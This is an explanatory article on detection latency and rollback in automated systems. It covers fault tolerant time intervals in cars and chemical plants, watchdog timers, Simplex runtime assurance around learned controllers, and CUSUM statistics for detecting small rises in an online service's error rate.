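# Detection latency and rollback in the safe operation of automated systems

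## What are detection latency and rollback, and why do they depend on each other?

Detection latency is the time between an automated system going wrong and a monitor, a person or the system itself recognising it. Rollback returns a system to an earlier state that its operators believe to be good. Both ideas come from the engineering of dependable systems such as spacecraft, cars and databases. They now also matter for websites and for AI agents, which are language models that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as files and browsers. Engineers in all these fields assume that some errors will get past their precautions, but they can still influence how long an error runs and how much of its effect they can undo.

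Operators can't roll back an error until they notice it, and the longer it runs unnoticed, the fewer good states remain to return to. How quickly they need to notice errors also depends on how much they can undo. Slow detection is acceptable if they can undo almost everything, but if a system's actions are final, they have to catch errors before the system acts on them.

### Fault, error and failure

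The usual distinction in computing between faults, errors and failures comes from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues. A fault is the cause of an error, or what investigators judge to be the cause. An error is the part of a system's state that may lead to a failure. A failure occurs when the error reaches users and the service they receive is no longer correct.

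Suppose a programmer types the wrong tax rate for one country into a billing program. The wrong rate is a fault, and it can lie dormant in the code for months if no customer from that country orders anything. The first such order activates the fault, and the program stores a wrong amount, which is an error. A failure occurs when the customer receives a bill for the wrong sum.

Many errors never cause a failure. A later computation may overwrite the wrong value, or nothing may ever read it. An error is latent while it is present but no message or signal has revealed it, and detection latency is how long it stays latent. This period starts when the error occurs, not when the fault does, because a dormant fault does no harm.

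Errors also spread within a component, as computation turns one wrong value into others, and between components. If the billing program passes its wrong amount to the accounting system, this failure is an external fault for the accounting system and causes errors there. Correcting the billing program does not remove those errors.

### From onset to recovery

Six points mark the course of an error that operators manage to deal with.

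| Point | What happens | In the billing example |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | The error comes into being | The program stores the first wrong amount |
| Detection | Someone or something recognises that the system has gone wrong | A customer complains |
| Diagnosis | Operators find the location and the cause | An engineer traces the amount to the tax rate |
| Decision | Operators choose a response | The team chooses to suspend billing for that country |
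| Containment | The error stops doing further harm | No more wrong bills go out |
| Recovery | The service is correct again | The rate and the stored amounts are right |

Detection latency is the time from the onset of a problem to its detection, and response time is the time from detection to containment. Recovery often comes much later, because stopping damage tends to be quicker than repairing it. NASA (2012), in a draft handbook on managing spacecraft faults, also distinguishes containment, which keeps a failure from causing further failures, from recovery, which restores the functions the mission needs, if necessary for a more modest goal. The order can vary, since operators who can stop a system safely may do so before diagnosing the problem.

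Detection, diagnosis, decision and response can each fail. In *Fault Management Metrics*, Johnson, Ghoshal and colleagues drew on work for NASA's Space Launch System rocket and treated the sequence as a chain of conditional probabilities. A diagnosis has value only if detection succeeded, a decision only if the diagnosis was right, and so on. If each of the four steps succeeds 95 times in 100 when the steps before it have succeeded, the whole chain succeeds about 81 times in 100.

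Companies that run online services often summarise the timeline of an incident in two averages, one of which is the mean time to detect. O'Reilly's *Using Incident Metrics to Improve SRE at Scale* (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping large services running) defines the time to detect as the time from the start of impact until an operator can see the incident. If "impact" means an effect on users, this figure leaves out any period before then when the error was latent, and it understates detection latency by that much.

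The other average is the mean time to recover. Octopus Deploy, a vendor of software-release tools, gives the usual calculation, which divides the total duration of all incidents, from start to end, by the number of incidents. Because each duration includes the time taken to detect the problem, a company can improve this average by noticing problems sooner, without repairing anything faster.

Neither average shows the long incidents, which are the dangerous ones. *Measuring Incident Duration*, a statistical analysis that starts from one company's published figures, models durations with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the duration follows a bell curve. In this model, 5% of incidents end within 9 minutes and half within 70 minutes, but 5% last more than 9 hours. The mean is about 153 minutes, more than twice the median. If harm became irreversible four hours after an incident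 began, an operator who looked only at the mean would expect to have almost an hour and a half to spare, but roughly one incident in six would last longer than that four-hour limit.

Average incident durations are also poor evidence of improvement. Davidovič concluded from simulations in *Incident Metrics in SRE* (Google, 2021) that mean time to recovery and mean time to mitigation are unsuitable for making decisions or analysing trends. *Measuring Incident Duration* reports simulated comparisons of 100 incidents before a change with 100 after it, about a year's worth on each side. A real 10% cut in duration reached statistical significance in only 8% of these comparisons, and detecting it reliably took around 4,000 incidents on each side. A halving of durations was detected about 97% of the time with 100 on each side.

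These figures assume a lognormal distribution, which does not fit every organisation's data. The skew is less in doubt. InfoQ, a software news site, reports it for the VOID, a database of incident reports, and notes that the median may be a better summary than the mean. The median does describe the typical incident better, but the upper tail matters more for safety.

### The timing condition

Let *L* be the detection latency, *R* the response time, and *T* the time from onset until harm becomes irreversible. Operators prevent irreversible harm only if

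$$L + R < T.$$

Johnson and colleagues describe a race between the effects of a failure and the response to it, where the response time includes detection, diagnosis and decision as well as the response itself. If a leak becomes dangerous in thirty seconds and the software takes a minute to notice it, even a valve that closes in one second will close too late.

Different industries have their own versions of *T*. NASA uses "time to criticality", the time a failure's effects take to irrevocably compromise an objective. Carmakers use the fault tolerant time interval from the safety standard ISO 26262. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) defines this as the minimum time from the occurrence of a fault to a possible hazardous event. Safety mechanisms have to detect the fault and react within that interval, which ends when the hazardous event begins, even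 if no one has been hurt. The same paper notes that engineers currently rely on subjective judgement to decide when the hazardous event begins, so the deadline may be less certain than the speed of the safety mechanisms that have to meet it.

There are three ways to satisfy the inequality: detect sooner, respond faster, or postpone the irreversible step.

Detecting a failure sooner usually requires a more sensitive alarm. Johnson and colleagues point out that a threshold closer to normal behaviour catches more failures but also produces more false alarms. Each false alarm can set off a response to a failure that does not exist. On a spacecraft, an unnecessary response may lose scientific data, take a spare component out of use, or end the mission.

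A faster response often means less diagnosis. In one example, an actuator on a spacecraft does not move, and the cause could be the actuator, its control electronics or the flight computer. The protective software switches to the spare actuator and waits to see whether it moves, then tries the spare electronics, then the spare computer. This search finds the fault without complex reasoning, but each wait adds to *R*, and the search helps only if one of the swaps works before the mission's goal is lost. Aborts on the Space Launch System avoid this search because the response is the same whichever detector fires first, so no time is spent choosing one.

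Postponing the irreversible step lengthens *T* without changing the detectors or the operators. A bank can hold a large transfer for a day before releasing it, and a file service can keep deleted files for a month. Users then have to wait longer or use more storage. Postponement is attractive when errors are hard to recognise, because it doesn't require a better detector, but someone still has to look for errors during the delay.

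### How harm grows with delay

Much harm builds up before the threshold in the inequality is reached, and the inequality does not count it. How much harm an hour of delay adds depends on how the error grows.

Suppose an error spoils 100 records an hour. After *t* hours it has spoiled 100*t* records, or 1,000 after ten hours. An operator who steps in one hour earlier saves 100 records, a tenth of the damage. Now suppose the error starts with one bad record and the number doubles every hour, because the system uses each bad record to produce another. After *t* hours there are 2<sup>*t*</sup> bad records, or 1,024 after ten hours. Stepping in one hour earlier halves the damage to 512 records.

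The two errors reach almost the same total at ten hours, but they grow differently. At five hours the steady error has spoiled 500 records and the doubling error 32. At nine hours the doubling error is still smaller, with 512 records against 900. An operator who ranked problems by their current size would put it second until about ten hours, and at twelve hours it would have spoiled 4,096. A real error can't double forever, because it runs out of records to spoil. But where errors cause further errors, most of the damage happens in the last hours before detection.

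### Rollback and the alternatives to it

*Fundamental Concepts of Dependability* (Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, 2001) defines rollback as returning a system to a checkpoint, a state saved before the error was detected. It defines rollforward as moving the system to a new state without detected errors. For the billing program, rollback means restoring last night's copy of the database, while rollforward means leaving the database in place and recalculating each wrong amount. Rollforward preserves the day's good work, but the engineers have to know exactly what is wrong. Rollback requires much less knowledge, provided that the checkpoint doesn't contain the error. If the error survives a rollback, operators can then try rollforward.

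Neither helps a customer who has already paid the wrong bill. That customer needs compensation, a new action that offsets one that can't be erased. In this case, it is a refund. Compensation may be incomplete, for instance if the overcharge pushed the customer into an overdraft. (In the dependability literature, Avižienis and colleagues use "compensation" differently, for cases where a system holds enough redundant information to remove an error immediately, as when three computers vote and the majority overrules a wrong result.) An action is irreversible if the people who took it can neither restore what it changed nor acceptably compensate for it.

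Operators can also move the system to a safe state, one in which it can stay without causing harm, such as a stopped machine. This contains the error but does not correct it. Operators can do it quickly because they don't have to find the cause first. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a nuclear power plant that shows signs of failure its operators cannot explain. The operators might shut it down, accepting the loss of service to avoid the risk of an explosion. Some systems, such as an aircraft in flight, cannot simply stop and have no other safe state they can reach quickly.

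Rollback removes the error but leaves the fault. If a team restores last night's database but the code still has the wrong tax rate for one country, the next order from that country produces the same error. Rolling back and retrying works well for what Avižienis and colleagues call elusive faults, which become active only under rare combinations of conditions that probably won't recur on the second attempt. If the same input activates the fault every time, retrying doesn't work, and somebody has to isolate or replace the faulty part.

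### Why late detection weakens rollback

A checkpoint is a state saved before an error is detected, but not necessarily before the error's onset. Any state that the system saved between onset and detection may contain the error. Suppose a company copies its database every night and keeps the last seven copies. If its engineers notice an error two days after onset, five of the seven copies are still clean. If they notice after ten days, none is clean, and a rollback would restore the error. Keeping more copies, or spacing them differently, gives engineers more time to notice an error but can require more storage.

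An older clean copy may exist, but restoring it would erase ten days of correct orders and payments along with the wrong ones. The team has to either restore the copy and re-enter the correct ones, or give up on rollback and fix the wrong records one by one.

Meanwhile, other people and systems have acted on the error. Customers have paid the wrong amounts, the accounting department has filed a tax return based on them, and a manager has used them to set next quarter's prices. Restoring the billing database undoes none of this. Each party has to learn of the error and make its own correction, and some will have taken steps they cannot reverse. As latency grows, operators therefore have to rely less on rollback and more on forward repair and compensation, which are slower and leave more of the error's effects in place.

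How fast detection has to be depends on the means of rollback. If the company keeps a month of clean, usable copies of its database, an error that stays inside the database can go unnoticed for weeks and still be reversible, though restoring a copy loses the work done since it was made. If a payment leaves the company at once and the recipient can spend it within minutes, *T* is a matter of minutes, and keeping more database copies won't lengthen it.

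## How much time is there to catch a fault before it does harm?

Safety engineers estimate *T*, the time a system can run with a fault before harm becomes irreversible. They divide this time between the parts that detect the fault and the parts that respond to it, so that detection time *L* and response time *R* satisfy *L* + *R* < *T*.

### The budget in cars

For carmakers, *T* is the fault tolerant time interval of ISO 26262. As *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) explains, *L* corresponds to the standard's fault detection time interval and *R* to its fault reaction time interval, which ends when the vehicle reaches a safe state. The standard measures time from the fault, whereas detection latency is measured from the error, but the two starting points coincide if the fault causes an error immediately.

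Engineers then have to divide the interval among sensors, computers, data links and brakes. ISO 26262 requires this but gives very little guidance on how to do it, according to *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019). If many components contribute to one function, their delays add up. Moving the work to one central computer saves time, but a fault in that computer can disable everything at once.

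Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stopped lorry. When the lorry is 35 metres ahead, a fault makes the driving software lose track of it. A simple backup system can brake at *a* = 8 m/s². From speed *v*, the braking distance is

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{20^2}{2 \times 8} = 25 \text{ m}.$$

The car can therefore travel another 10 metres, which takes 500 milliseconds, before it has to start braking. Every 100 milliseconds of delay uses up 2 metres. One possible budget is as follows.

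| Step | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| The backup detects that the software has lost the lorry | 200 ms | 4 m |
| The backup takes control | 50 ms | 1 m |
| The brakes build up pressure | 150 ms | 3 m |
| The car brakes to a standstill | 2,500 ms | 25 m |
| Distance left over | | 2 m |

If detection takes 350 milliseconds instead of 200, braking starts 24 metres from the lorry and the car hits it at about 14 km/h. Another 100 milliseconds of delay raises the impact speed to about 25 km/h. A human driver would struggle to take over in the time available.

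*T* is 500 milliseconds here, although an unbraked car would take 1,750 milliseconds to reach the lorry. An engineer who ended the interval at the collision would overestimate the available time by a factor of 3.5, so the subjective judgement of when a hazardous event begins can matter a great deal. *T* also depends on speed. At 30 m/s the braking distance is about 56 metres, so a car 35 metres from the lorry could not stop in time even if it braked immediately.

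### The budget in chemical plants

Chemical engineers use the term "process safety time" for the time between a failure in the process or its control system and the hazardous event that follows if no safety function acts. *Process Safety Time*, a glossary entry from EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, takes this definition from IEC 61508. That is the general standard for electronic safety systems, which the ISO committee adapted to produce ISO 26262.

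In practice, the time of the original failure may be unknown. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, a briefing note on automatic shutdown functions, therefore measures the time from the trip point, the reading at which the shutdown system is set to act. This interval is easier to measure, but it leaves out the time between the failure and the pressure or temperature reaching the trip point.

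A common rule of thumb is that the shutdown should take less than half the process safety time. Dearden argues that the margin should depend on how much the equipment will slow with age, as valves stick and deposits build up on sensors. If a vessel would burst 20 seconds after the trip point, the rule allows a response time of 10 seconds. That response time would grow to 20 seconds over ten years if the equipment slowed by 7% a year, compounded, a rate Dearden considers disconcertingly high. For valves and sensors in clean service he suggests 2%, at which a shutdown that takes 16 seconds when new would take about 19.5 after ten years. He offers these rates as starting values for engineers who have no measurements. He also subtracts an allowance for inaccuracy in the trip setting.

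In Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast*, a speaker involved in revising the process-industry standard calls the definition only partly helpful for deciding how fast equipment must respond. The revision group has defined another term, maximum equipment response time, for that purpose.

### Faults that stay hidden until a test

A shutdown valve may stand open for years. If it sticks in that position, nobody notices, because nothing has required it to close. The valve's failure is a dormant fault in the plant, and it stays hidden until someone tests the valve or an emergency requires it to close.

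Engineers measure this risk by the average probability of failure on demand. Dan and Liu (2024) define it as the average probability that a system can't perform its function when the need arises. Let λ be the rate of dangerous failures that nothing reveals between tests, and let τ be the time between tests. If the valve works immediately after a test, the probability that it has failed by time *t* is

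$$P(t) = 1 - e^{-\lambda t} \approx \lambda t,$$

where the approximation holds when λ*t* is small. An emergency can come at any moment between two tests, so the average over the interval is

$$\text{PFD}_{\text{avg}} \approx \frac{1}{\tau}\int_0^{\tau} \lambda t \, dt = \frac{\lambda \tau}{2}.$$

The probability that the valve fails to shut down in an emergency is its failure rate multiplied by the average detection latency. A failure is equally likely at any point between tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval. With one failure per million hours and a test every year (8,760 hours), the probability is about 0.0044, or one failed shutdown in 230 emergencies. A monthly test (730 hours) reduces it to about 0.00037, or one in 2,700, because failures stay hidden for a twelfth as long, although the valve fails just as often.

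This calculation assumes that the failure rate is constant, which excludes valves that are wearing out, and that λτ is small. At λτ = 1 the approximation gives 0.5, while the exact average is 0.37. It also assumes that emergencies are independent of the timing of tests and failures. The formula covers a single device, not a set of duplicates that one cause could disable together.

It also assumes that repair follows the test immediately. Dan and Liu, in *Performance assessment of subsea safety systems subject to heterogeneous failure modes*, point out that earlier work ignored repair time. If the plant keeps running unprotected during a 72-hour repair, the average rises by about 0.00007, which is less than 2% of the figure for yearly tests but about 20% of the figure for monthly ones.

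Finally, the test has to reveal every failure. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives the example of a valve with 0.016 dangerous failures a year. With a full test every four years, its average probability of failure on demand is 0.032. Adding partial tests every three months, which move the valve without closing it completely, lowers the probability to 0.015. Partial tests reveal some faults, such as a stuck valve, but not others, such as a valve that doesn't close fully. Failures that only the full test can find account for 0.014 of the remaining 0.015, so more frequent partial tests would reduce it very little.

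### Watchdog timers

A computer that controls a machine can hang at any moment, and a monthly test would detect the hang far too late. Many such computers have a watchdog timer, a counter that runs separately from the main program. Suppose the counter starts at 50 milliseconds and counts down. A working program resets it to 50 every 10 milliseconds, so it never reaches zero. If the program hangs, the counter runs out, and the timer restarts the computer or puts the machine into a safe state.

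Detection takes 50 milliseconds if the program hangs just after resetting the timer, and 40 if it hangs just before the next reset. Engineers can shorten the delay by choosing a smaller starting value, but the value has to exceed the longest normal gap between resets. Otherwise the timer will restart a healthy program that is just slow.

*LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (2026) reports that a robot's safety system detected a hung neural-network processor in about 2 milliseconds, a missing "heartbeat" signal in 52, and a sensor fault in 2,010. The last two took longer because the designers set thresholds of 50 and 2,000 milliseconds to avoid reacting to brief disturbances. A car at 20 m/s would travel about 40 metres before the sensor fault was detected. Restarting the hardware after a severe fault takes about 40 seconds,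 so the design includes a duplicate computer that keeps working in the meantime.

Timers can also reveal missing messages. An emergency braking routine that runs only when lidar and radar readings arrive will not run if the readings never come. In an example from *Maxwait* (2026), a timer triggers the routine instead, and the routine waits for the readings only up to a set limit. It can then detect that one is missing and either continue with the other or call a fault handler. This works even if the whole network fails, as long as the local computer is running.

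But a program can reset its watchdog on time and still produce wrong commands. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial on monitoring control systems, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) mention "reasonableness checks", which test whether incoming data lie within a plausible range. A plausible command can still steer a vehicle into a wall. To prevent that, a monitor has to predict where the command would take the vehicle.

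### Runtime assurance and the Simplex architecture

Runtime assurance places such a monitor between a complex controller and the machine. One form of it, the Simplex architecture, switches to a simple, trusted controller when necessary. The computer scientist Lui Sha described it in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, presents it as a general technique for combining two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

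Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates the idea with a system that has two sorting programs, a fast one that nobody has managed to verify and a slow one that is proven correct. The system runs the fast program under a timer, prevents it from adding, changing or deleting items, and checks that the resulting list is in order. If the list is late or wrong, the slow program sorts the items instead.

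Sorting is an easy case because a computer can check the answer before anyone uses it. A monitor often can't determine whether a steering command is correct, but it may be able to determine whether the machine would remain recoverable after carrying it out. Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the older and better understood control laws of the 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle.

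A typical control cycle has these steps:

1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor reads the machine's state and predicts where it could be before the simple controller is able to act.
3. If the simple controller could recover from all of those states, the monitor lets the command through.
4. If not, the simple controller takes over.
5. Once the machine is well inside the recoverable region, the complex controller can resume.

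The boundary of that region lies some way before the accident. Hobbs and colleagues describe a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't crashed yet, but no controller can save it. With instant braking, a car at distance *d* from an obstacle is recoverable if *v*²/2*a* ≤ *d*. If a delay δ passes before the brakes act, the condition becomes

$$v\delta + \frac{v^2}{2a} \le d,$$

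and the highest permitted speed is

$$v_{\max} = -a\delta + \sqrt{a^2\delta^2 + 2ad}.$$

For the car in the braking example, this gives the following limits.

| Delay before braking | Distance needed at 20 m/s | Highest safe speed at 35 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 25 m | 23.7 m/s |
| 100 ms | 27 m | 22.9 m/s |
| 200 ms | 29 m | 22.1 m/s |
| 500 ms | 35 m | 20.0 m/s |
| 1,000 ms | 45 m | 17.0 m/s |

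Each extra 100 milliseconds that the monitor takes to detect a fault shrinks the region in which the complex controller may drive. A slow monitor can be as safe as a fast one only if it intervenes earlier, so the car has to drive more slowly or keep a greater distance.

The table assumes that the car holds its speed during the delay, but a faulty controller might accelerate. At 3 m/s² for 500 milliseconds, the car would need just over 39 metres instead of 35. Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) allow for this in *SOTER*, a programming framework for robots, by considering every command the untrusted controller could give. Their monitor runs once every Δ and hands control to the simple controller if any of those commands could take the robot out of the safe region within 2Δ. One Δ covers the wait until the next check, and the other covers the wait until the simple controller next runs. They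 proved that the robot stays in the safe region, provided the simple controller can keep it there from any starting point inside. A larger Δ leaves the simple controller in charge more of the time, but a very small one can make control switch back and forth.

Intervening too early also causes problems. The US F-16 fighter has a runtime assurance system that pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. To find out when pilots would accept this, researchers in 1995 had them fly towards the ground and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, the designers decided that a recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. One pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn, and his aircraft fell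 from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues report that the system recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground, as the instructor was making his third radio call.

### Switching around learned controllers

Engineers usually can't verify a large neural network the way they verify a simple controller, and Simplex doesn't require them to. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, using a small network to balance a rod on a rotating arm. The network ran under Linux, while the monitor and a simple controller ran in an isolated part of the same chip. Every 2 milliseconds the monitor checked whether the simple controller could still recover the rod and whether fresh commands were arriving from the network.

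The researchers reduced the rod's position and motion to one number, which was 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the estimated recoverable region. The simple controller took over at 1 and returned control to the network only when the number fell below 0.1, which prevented rapid switching. When someone pushed the rod hard, the network drove it towards instability and the simple controller brought it back. In 10,000 measurements, the slowest complete control loop took 3.976 of the 4 milliseconds available.

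The demonstration succeeded, but it does not prove that the system is safe. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteeing safety would require the monitor to check the predicted next state, because one bad command could carry the rod beyond recovery before the following check. They left out the prediction to save computing time. Their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious, and the problem never occurred in their experiments.

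A cautious estimate of the safe region also limits what the network may do. To reduce this restriction, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, use several fallback controllers instead of one. Their system works out the safe region for the current situation and can switch between fallbacks, which gives the network more freedom to act. It kept a path-following robot safe when the researchers injected faults and when a network trained to imitate recorded driving was in control.

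*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the idea to perception instead of control and lets the learned and safety components share information. An earlier variant, Neural Simplex, allowed limited communication from the simple controller to the complex one to avoid unnecessary takeovers. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, proposes predicting a machine's possible future states while it runs. The prediction has to fit within the available computing time, since making it also adds delay.

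Hobbs and colleagues advise against runtime assurance where a simple controller would meet the requirements by itself. The extra monitor and switch cost money, need testing and can fail too.

### Systems without a safe state or a known deadline

Both the time budget and Simplex depend on engineers knowing what safe state the system can fall back to and roughly how long it has to get there. This is difficult even for some physical systems. A self-driving car, for example, can't simply switch itself off on a motorway. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) deals with cars that have to keep operating after a failure, using a fallback with limited functions for a limited time. Engineers can still define a safe state for these cars and build the equipment to reach it.

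The monitor also needs reliable information about its surroundings. Desai and colleagues demonstrated their method on a drone in a city with no wind, where all obstacles were fixed and known in advance. They assumed that the drone's estimates of its own state were accurate within known bounds.

Many AI services have no quantities like distance and speed from which to calculate when a mistake becomes irreversible. If a chatbot gives wrong advice about a medicine, the harm may come in ten minutes, next month or never, depending on what the reader does. Switching the chatbot off may not be safe if people have come to rely on it. A fallback doesn't have to do everything the complex system does, so "stop and ask a person" can work for tasks that can wait, but something still has to detect when to use it.

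*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) applies the same idea to AI agents that propose changes to cloud computing systems. A gate holds each change until it passes review. The gate can strictly enforce the review, but the reviewers' judgement that a change is correct is still probabilistic and depends on how well they are calibrated. The gate can therefore only lower the probability of a bad change, whereas a braking monitor can calculate whether the car will stop in time.

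Postponing an agent's payments would give its operators a known minimum *T*. A chatbot's answer reaches the reader at once, so its operators have no known *T*. They can only try to detect faults sooner, for instance with statistical alarms that respond to a rise in errors.

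## How quickly can monitoring detect a small rise in errors?

Suppose an online service normally gets 1% of its answers wrong, and a faulty update raises this to 2%. Because some errors are normal, operators can't detect the fault from a single wrong answer and have to gather evidence over many requests. Most alarms will be false if they sound one after a handful of errors, but many more users will get wrong answers if they wait until they are certain.

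Quickest change detection is the branch of statistics that studies how to raise an alarm as soon as possible after a change, for a given frequency of false alarms. It assumes that observations follow one probability distribution until some unknown moment and a different one afterwards.

### Page's CUSUM procedure

Early factory inspectors used control charts, which compare each measurement with fixed limits without using earlier ones. This works for large jumps, but Veeravalli and Banerjee warn in *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) that it can be unacceptably slow for small ones. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed adding up the evidence from successive measurements instead, a procedure known as CUSUM, for "cumulative sum".

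1. Start with a score *W* of zero.
2. After each request, work out how much more likely the result is at the bad error rate than at the normal one, and take the logarithm. A wrong answer gives ln(0.02/0.01) = +0.693. A correct answer gives ln(0.98/0.99) = −0.0102.
3. Add this number to *W*. If *W* falls below zero, set it back to zero.
4. Raise the alarm when *W* reaches a threshold *b*.

In symbols, with *f*₀ for the normal distribution of results, *f*₁ for the bad one and *X* for the latest result,

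$$W_{n+1} = \max\left(0,\; W_n + \ln\frac{f_1(X_{n+1})}{f_0(X_{n+1})}\right).$$

One wrong answer raises *W* by about as much as 68 correct ones lower it. At an error rate of 1%, *W* falls by an average of 0.0031 per request, so it stays near zero. At 2%, it rises by an average of 0.0039 per request and climbs towards the threshold. Without the reset in step 3, months of good service would push *W* far below zero, and after a new fault it would have to climb all the way back before it could set off the alarm.

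### Lorden's bound

Page wanted a scheme that factories could use easily, and he did not prove that his was the best. *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution* (Lorden, 1971) supplied the theory. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024), a review of Lorden's work, treats that paper as the first to judge such procedures by their worst case. Lorden averaged the detection delay over the observations after the change, but assumed that the change comes at the worst moment, after the least favourable observations. For CUSUM, that means *W* is at zero when the fault begins.

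Let *G* be the mean number of observations between false alarms when nothing is wrong. Let *D* be the Kullback-Leibler divergence of bad behaviour from normal behaviour, which is the average amount that one observation adds to the evidence after the change. If the error rate rises from *p* to *q*,

$$D = q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

Lorden proved that, as *G* becomes large, the shortest achievable delay approaches

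$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\ln G}{D},$$

and that CUSUM achieves it with a threshold of ln *G*. Later work, which Veeravalli and Banerjee describe, showed that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion, even when *G* is not large.

Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, offers the intuition that the alarm needs ln *G* units of evidence and each observation after the change supplies *D* units on average. The threshold is logarithmic because normal traffic rarely looks very bad by chance. Starting from any given request, the probability that normal results will ever make the bad rate look *G* times as likely as the normal rate is at most 1/*G*.

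For a rise in the error rate from 1% to 2%, *D* is 0.0039. If operators accept one false alarm per million requests, ln *G* is 13.8 and the delay is about 3,500 requests. A service that handles a million requests a day would sound the alarm after about five minutes, by which time the fault would have caused about 35 extra wrong answers.

Reducing false alarms from one per million requests to one per billion lengthens the delay only to about 5,300 requests. The size of the rise in errors affects the delay much more, as these figures for *G* = 1,000,000 show.

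| Error rate rises from 1% to | *D* | Delay in requests |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 0.169 | 82 |
| 5% | 0.041 | 330 |
| 2% | 0.0039 | 3,500 |
| 1.5% | 0.0011 | 12,600 |
| 1.08% | 0.000032 | 440,000 |

For small rises in errors, detection time is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the rise, so a rise half as large takes about four times as long to detect.

The formula holds in the limit of very rare false alarms, and at ordinary settings it overstates the shortest possible delay. A threshold of ln *G* guarantees an average of at least *G* requests between false alarms. For the rise to 2%, the actual average is roughly 400 million requests. If engineers lowered the threshold until the average was one million, CUSUM would detect the rise after about 1,800 requests instead of 3,500.

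### Dilution

The last row of the table is a large fault that looks small. Suppose an update raises the error rate from 1% to 11%, but only for the 0.8% of requests that one group of servers handles. (One of the faults that degraded Anthropic's Claude models in 2025 also began in a small share of requests.) The overall error rate becomes

$$0.992 \times 1\% + 0.008 \times 11\% = 1.08\%.$$

An alarm on the overall error rate goes off after about 440,000 requests, or ten and a half hours at a million requests a day. By then the fault has caused about 350 extra wrong answers. A separate CUSUM that watches only the affected servers, with the same threshold, raises an alarm after 82 of their requests. The whole service receives about 10,000 requests in that time, so the alarm comes after 15 minutes and about eight extra wrong answers.

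Lower thresholds would shorten both delays. If each alarm averaged exactly one false alarm per million requests it watches, the delays would be about 80,000 and 8,000 requests, and the separate alarm would still be ten times faster.

*From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025), a survey of machine-learning monitoring, reports that failures often occur in small subsets of the inputs, which engineers call slices. The survey lists this as a common difficulty because such failures don't show in global figures and go unnoticed unless someone monitors the slices.

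### The cost of watching many slices

Operators rarely know in advance which slice of traffic will go wrong, so they have to watch many. Suppose they divide the traffic into 125 slices of 0.8% each. If each slice has its own alarm, which goes off falsely once per million requests in that slice, the service as a whole also has one false alarm per million requests.

If the operators had known which slice to watch, they could have allowed all the false alarms to come from that slice. One false alarm per million requests overall is one per 8,000 requests in the slice. The threshold would have been ln 8,000 = 9.0 instead of 13.8, and the delay would have been 53 of the slice's requests instead of 82. Watching *K* slices instead of one therefore adds ln *K* to the threshold and (ln *K*)/*D* to the delay.

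Operators can look for a concentrated fault with only a modest increase in delay. They could divide the same traffic in ten different ways, for instance by language, device and software version. To keep the same total number of false alarms, they would need to add another ln 10 to the threshold, which would raise the delay from 82 requests to 95. But evidence accumulates slowly in very small slices. A slice that receives ten requests a day would need more than a week to reach 82.

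An operator also learns little from a guarantee for each slice about whether a particular report is right. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, point out that any system with a finite *G* will eventually raise a false alarm. If nothing has changed and an operator waits for the first alarm, every slice reported is a false discovery, even if the wait averages 10,000 observations. They therefore divide the error by the expected monitoring time. An operator who expects to monitor for 1,000 steps and accepts that an average of 10% of the reported slices may be false would set the limit at 0.1/1,000 = 0.0001 per step.

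Their method can also use strong evidence in several slices to lower the threshold for the others. An alarm that pools moderate evidence from many slices may go off even sooner, but it doesn't show which slices changed. That may be enough for a team that can withdraw a whole release, but a team that has to repair one group of servers needs an alarm that identifies the slices that changed.

### Sampling, batches and noisy measures

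The calculations so far assume that someone checks every answer correctly and at once. If reviewers check a random 1% of answers, they still need to check about 3,500 to notice the rise to 2%, and the service will have handled about 350,000 requests by then. At a million requests a day, detection would take about eight and a half hours, compared with five minutes when every answer is checked.

Reviewers can reduce this delay by checking more when they suspect a problem. *A new look at warning and action lines of surveillance schemes* (1992) proposes sampling at a constant rate until CUSUM signals, then collecting data as fast as possible until the signal disappears or someone stops the process. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe a related scheme that skips observations while the estimated probability of a change is below one threshold and raises the alarm when it exceeds a higher one.

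Batch reporting adds a delay that no statistical method can remove. If a dashboard updates once an hour and five minutes of data are enough to detect a rise in errors, operators will still not see the evidence for another half an hour on average.

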